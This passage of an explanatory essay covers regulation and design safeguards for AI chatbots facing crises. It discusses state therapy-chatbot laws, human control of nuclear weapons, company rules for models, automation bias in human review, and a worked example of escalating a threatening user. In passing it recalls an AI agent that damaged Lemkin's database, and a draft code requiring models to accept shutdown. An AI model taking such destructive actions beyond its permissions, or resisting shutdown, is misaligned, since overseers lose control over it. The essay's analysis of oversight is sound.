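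According to Lopopolo's *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI* (2026), Nevada also bans AI therapy, and school staff there can't ask an AI system to judge from a student's words whether the student is in crisis. Utah instead allows therapy chatbots if they disclose that they are AI and protect users' data. New York requires companion chatbots to detect signs of self-harm and refer the user to a crisis line. Washington has a similar requirement, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

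*5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists new restrictions in Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Tennessee's law is the mildest because it forbids only AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals.

New York's approach fits the threshold rule well. Showing a crisis line's number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so a chatbot can show it even when the probability of danger is low. That probability would be far too low to justify detaining someone, and New York's rule does not require the chatbot to arrange a detention.

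### Human control of nuclear weapons

Some governments have made a narrower promise about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. The United States, Britain and France had promised in a 2022 joint paper to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions.

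The word "informing" matters because a president might make the final decision freely but rely on a model's mistaken assessment that the enemy is about to attack. The promise by Biden and Xi would permit that. The earlier commitment requires people to be involved in preparing the assessment but does not specify how much they must check. Both are political commitments that outsiders cannot verify.

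### Rules written for the models

AI companies also write rules for their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful before destructive actions, because that is usually when pausing for human confirmation is most worth the delay. It also wants Claude, for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, partly because it does not think Claude's judgement is good enough yet. Anthropic's own staff can still report a user.

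Anthropic warns Claude against assuming malice on little evidence. Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that Claude should assume good intent if a user asks which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask probably want to avoid an accident.

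This is a sensible way to use base rates, and it lets Claude refuse a request when even rare misuse would be catastrophic. It is less helpful with the man in the car, because few people write that they are parked outside the house of someone they have threatened to kill, so it is hard to imagine what the people who send such messages intend.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after publishing its constitution, which describes how it wants its models to behave, yet the two models behaved very differently in Touchent's nuclear game. A company's written aims therefore don't determine how each of its models will behave, so the models have to be tested.

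Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above completing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so no model's behaviour could show how well it worked.

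An agent that followed such a code would have left Lemkin's database alone. But failing a task is safe only if nothing terrible happens while the task is undone. If the task is to decide whether the man outside the house is dangerous, a model that stops leaves his brother unprotected, so someone else has to take over.

### Safeguards and their weaknesses

A chatbot that is unsure what a person means can ask. Research cited by Judd and colleagues suggests that asking about suicide carries little risk, but chatbots often don't ask, and people may not answer honestly. In *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide* (2003), Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs studied patients who died by suicide in hospital or soon after leaving. Of these patients, 78% had denied suicidal thoughts in their last recorded communication on the subject.

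If 78% of people in danger of suicide deny having suicidal thoughts when asked, and so does nearly everyone else, a denial reduces the odds of danger by only about a fifth. That figure probably understates the value of a denial, because the study included only people who died, and those who admitted suicidal thoughts may have been more likely to get help and survive. Still, an admission is much more informative than a denial.

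A model can also abstain when its confidence is low. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested a question-answering system on both familiar and unfamiliar material. When the system relied on its own probabilities, it had to decline 52% of the questions to keep 80% of its answers correct. A second program, trained to predict the system's errors, reduced this to 44%.

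Abstaining can prevent errors, but it leaves many cases for someone else to handle. It also fails when a model is confidently wrong. The chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested were confident every time they missed an emergency.

Taking a reversible step first keeps other options open, as waiting for the letter did in the life-support example. But a reversible step can still reduce what a company learns, as OpenAI's ban on Van Rootselaar's account did.

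Laws rely on human review more than on any other safeguard, but experiments give reason to doubt that it works by itself. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists were right in less than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion.

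The AI Act's remedy for automation bias is to make reviewers aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law puts too much responsibility on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. For example, a reviewer with 30 seconds per case may defer to the model despite knowing about automation bias.

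In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested measures such as making people decide for themselves before seeing the machine's suggestion. These measures reduced overreliance more than explaining the suggestion did, but people liked the most effective designs least. A company under pressure to work quickly might therefore drop them.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check that oversight works, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that a reviewer can override the model, but not that she ever does so when it is wrong. A useful experiment for a chatbot company would be to mix cases with known errors into the reviewers' normal work and count how many they catch.

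Backups and appeals help only when the harm from a mistake can be undone. Appeals also mainly reveal cases where a company wrongly suspected someone, because a dangerous user whom it wrongly cleared has no reason to complain.

### From the first flag to a decision

Suppose that the company uses these safeguards on the million users in the earlier example, 10 of whom are planning violence. Its model flags 9 of them and about 1,000 harmless people. The chatbot asks each flagged user what they meant, and a reviewer reads the conversations that still look worrying. The results of the last two steps below are invented to show how the process works:

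| After this step | Harmless people still suspected | Planners still suspected | Chance that a suspect is planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model flags messages | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| The chatbot asks what the user meant | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| A reviewer judges the whole conversation without seeing the model's verdict | 20 | 7 | 26% |

At the start, calling the police about everyone flagged would make sense only if missing a planner was about 111 times as bad as reporting an innocent person. By the end, it would need to be only about three times as bad. The lower figure depends on the reviewer judging independently of the model. If she saw the model's verdict first and cleared only half of the remaining harmless people, the company would report 100 harmless people to the police, and about 7% of its reports would be correct.

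The question and the review make false alarms less likely, but in this example each also clears one real planner, so the company now misses three of the ten real planners instead of one. It should keep the cleared cases long enough to reopen them if the same person writes something new.

After the man's remark about the car, the chatbot could ask whether he means it and what he plans to do if his brother takes the car again. If he says he was only venting, the company might keep a record but take no further action. When he writes from outside the house two nights later, the chatbot should send an urgent alert to a human reviewer without waiting for him to answer. Meanwhile, it can ask him to drive away and offer him a crisis line. The case should also go to the reviewer if the model can't tell what he intends.

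The reviewer needs both conversations in full, including the chatbot's replies, because one of those replies may have prompted what he wrote. She records her own view before comparing it with the model's. If they disagree, a second reviewer could help, but with a man already at the door, the delay may do more harm than the second opinion does good. Given his threat and his location, the company may well have to call.

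The remaining steps reduce the harm if the company's judgement is wrong, though they do not make it more accurate. The reviewer can tell the police exactly what the user wrote and where he says he is, and make clear that nobody has confirmed a weapon or a plan. That may lead officers to speak to him before they use force. The company can suspend his account instead of deleting it, let him appeal, and ask the police what they found. If they find him asleep in his car with no weapon, he should be able to get his account back and have the company correct its record of him. If the company had decided not to call, it could use the saved conversation to reconsider, but only until he got out of the car.
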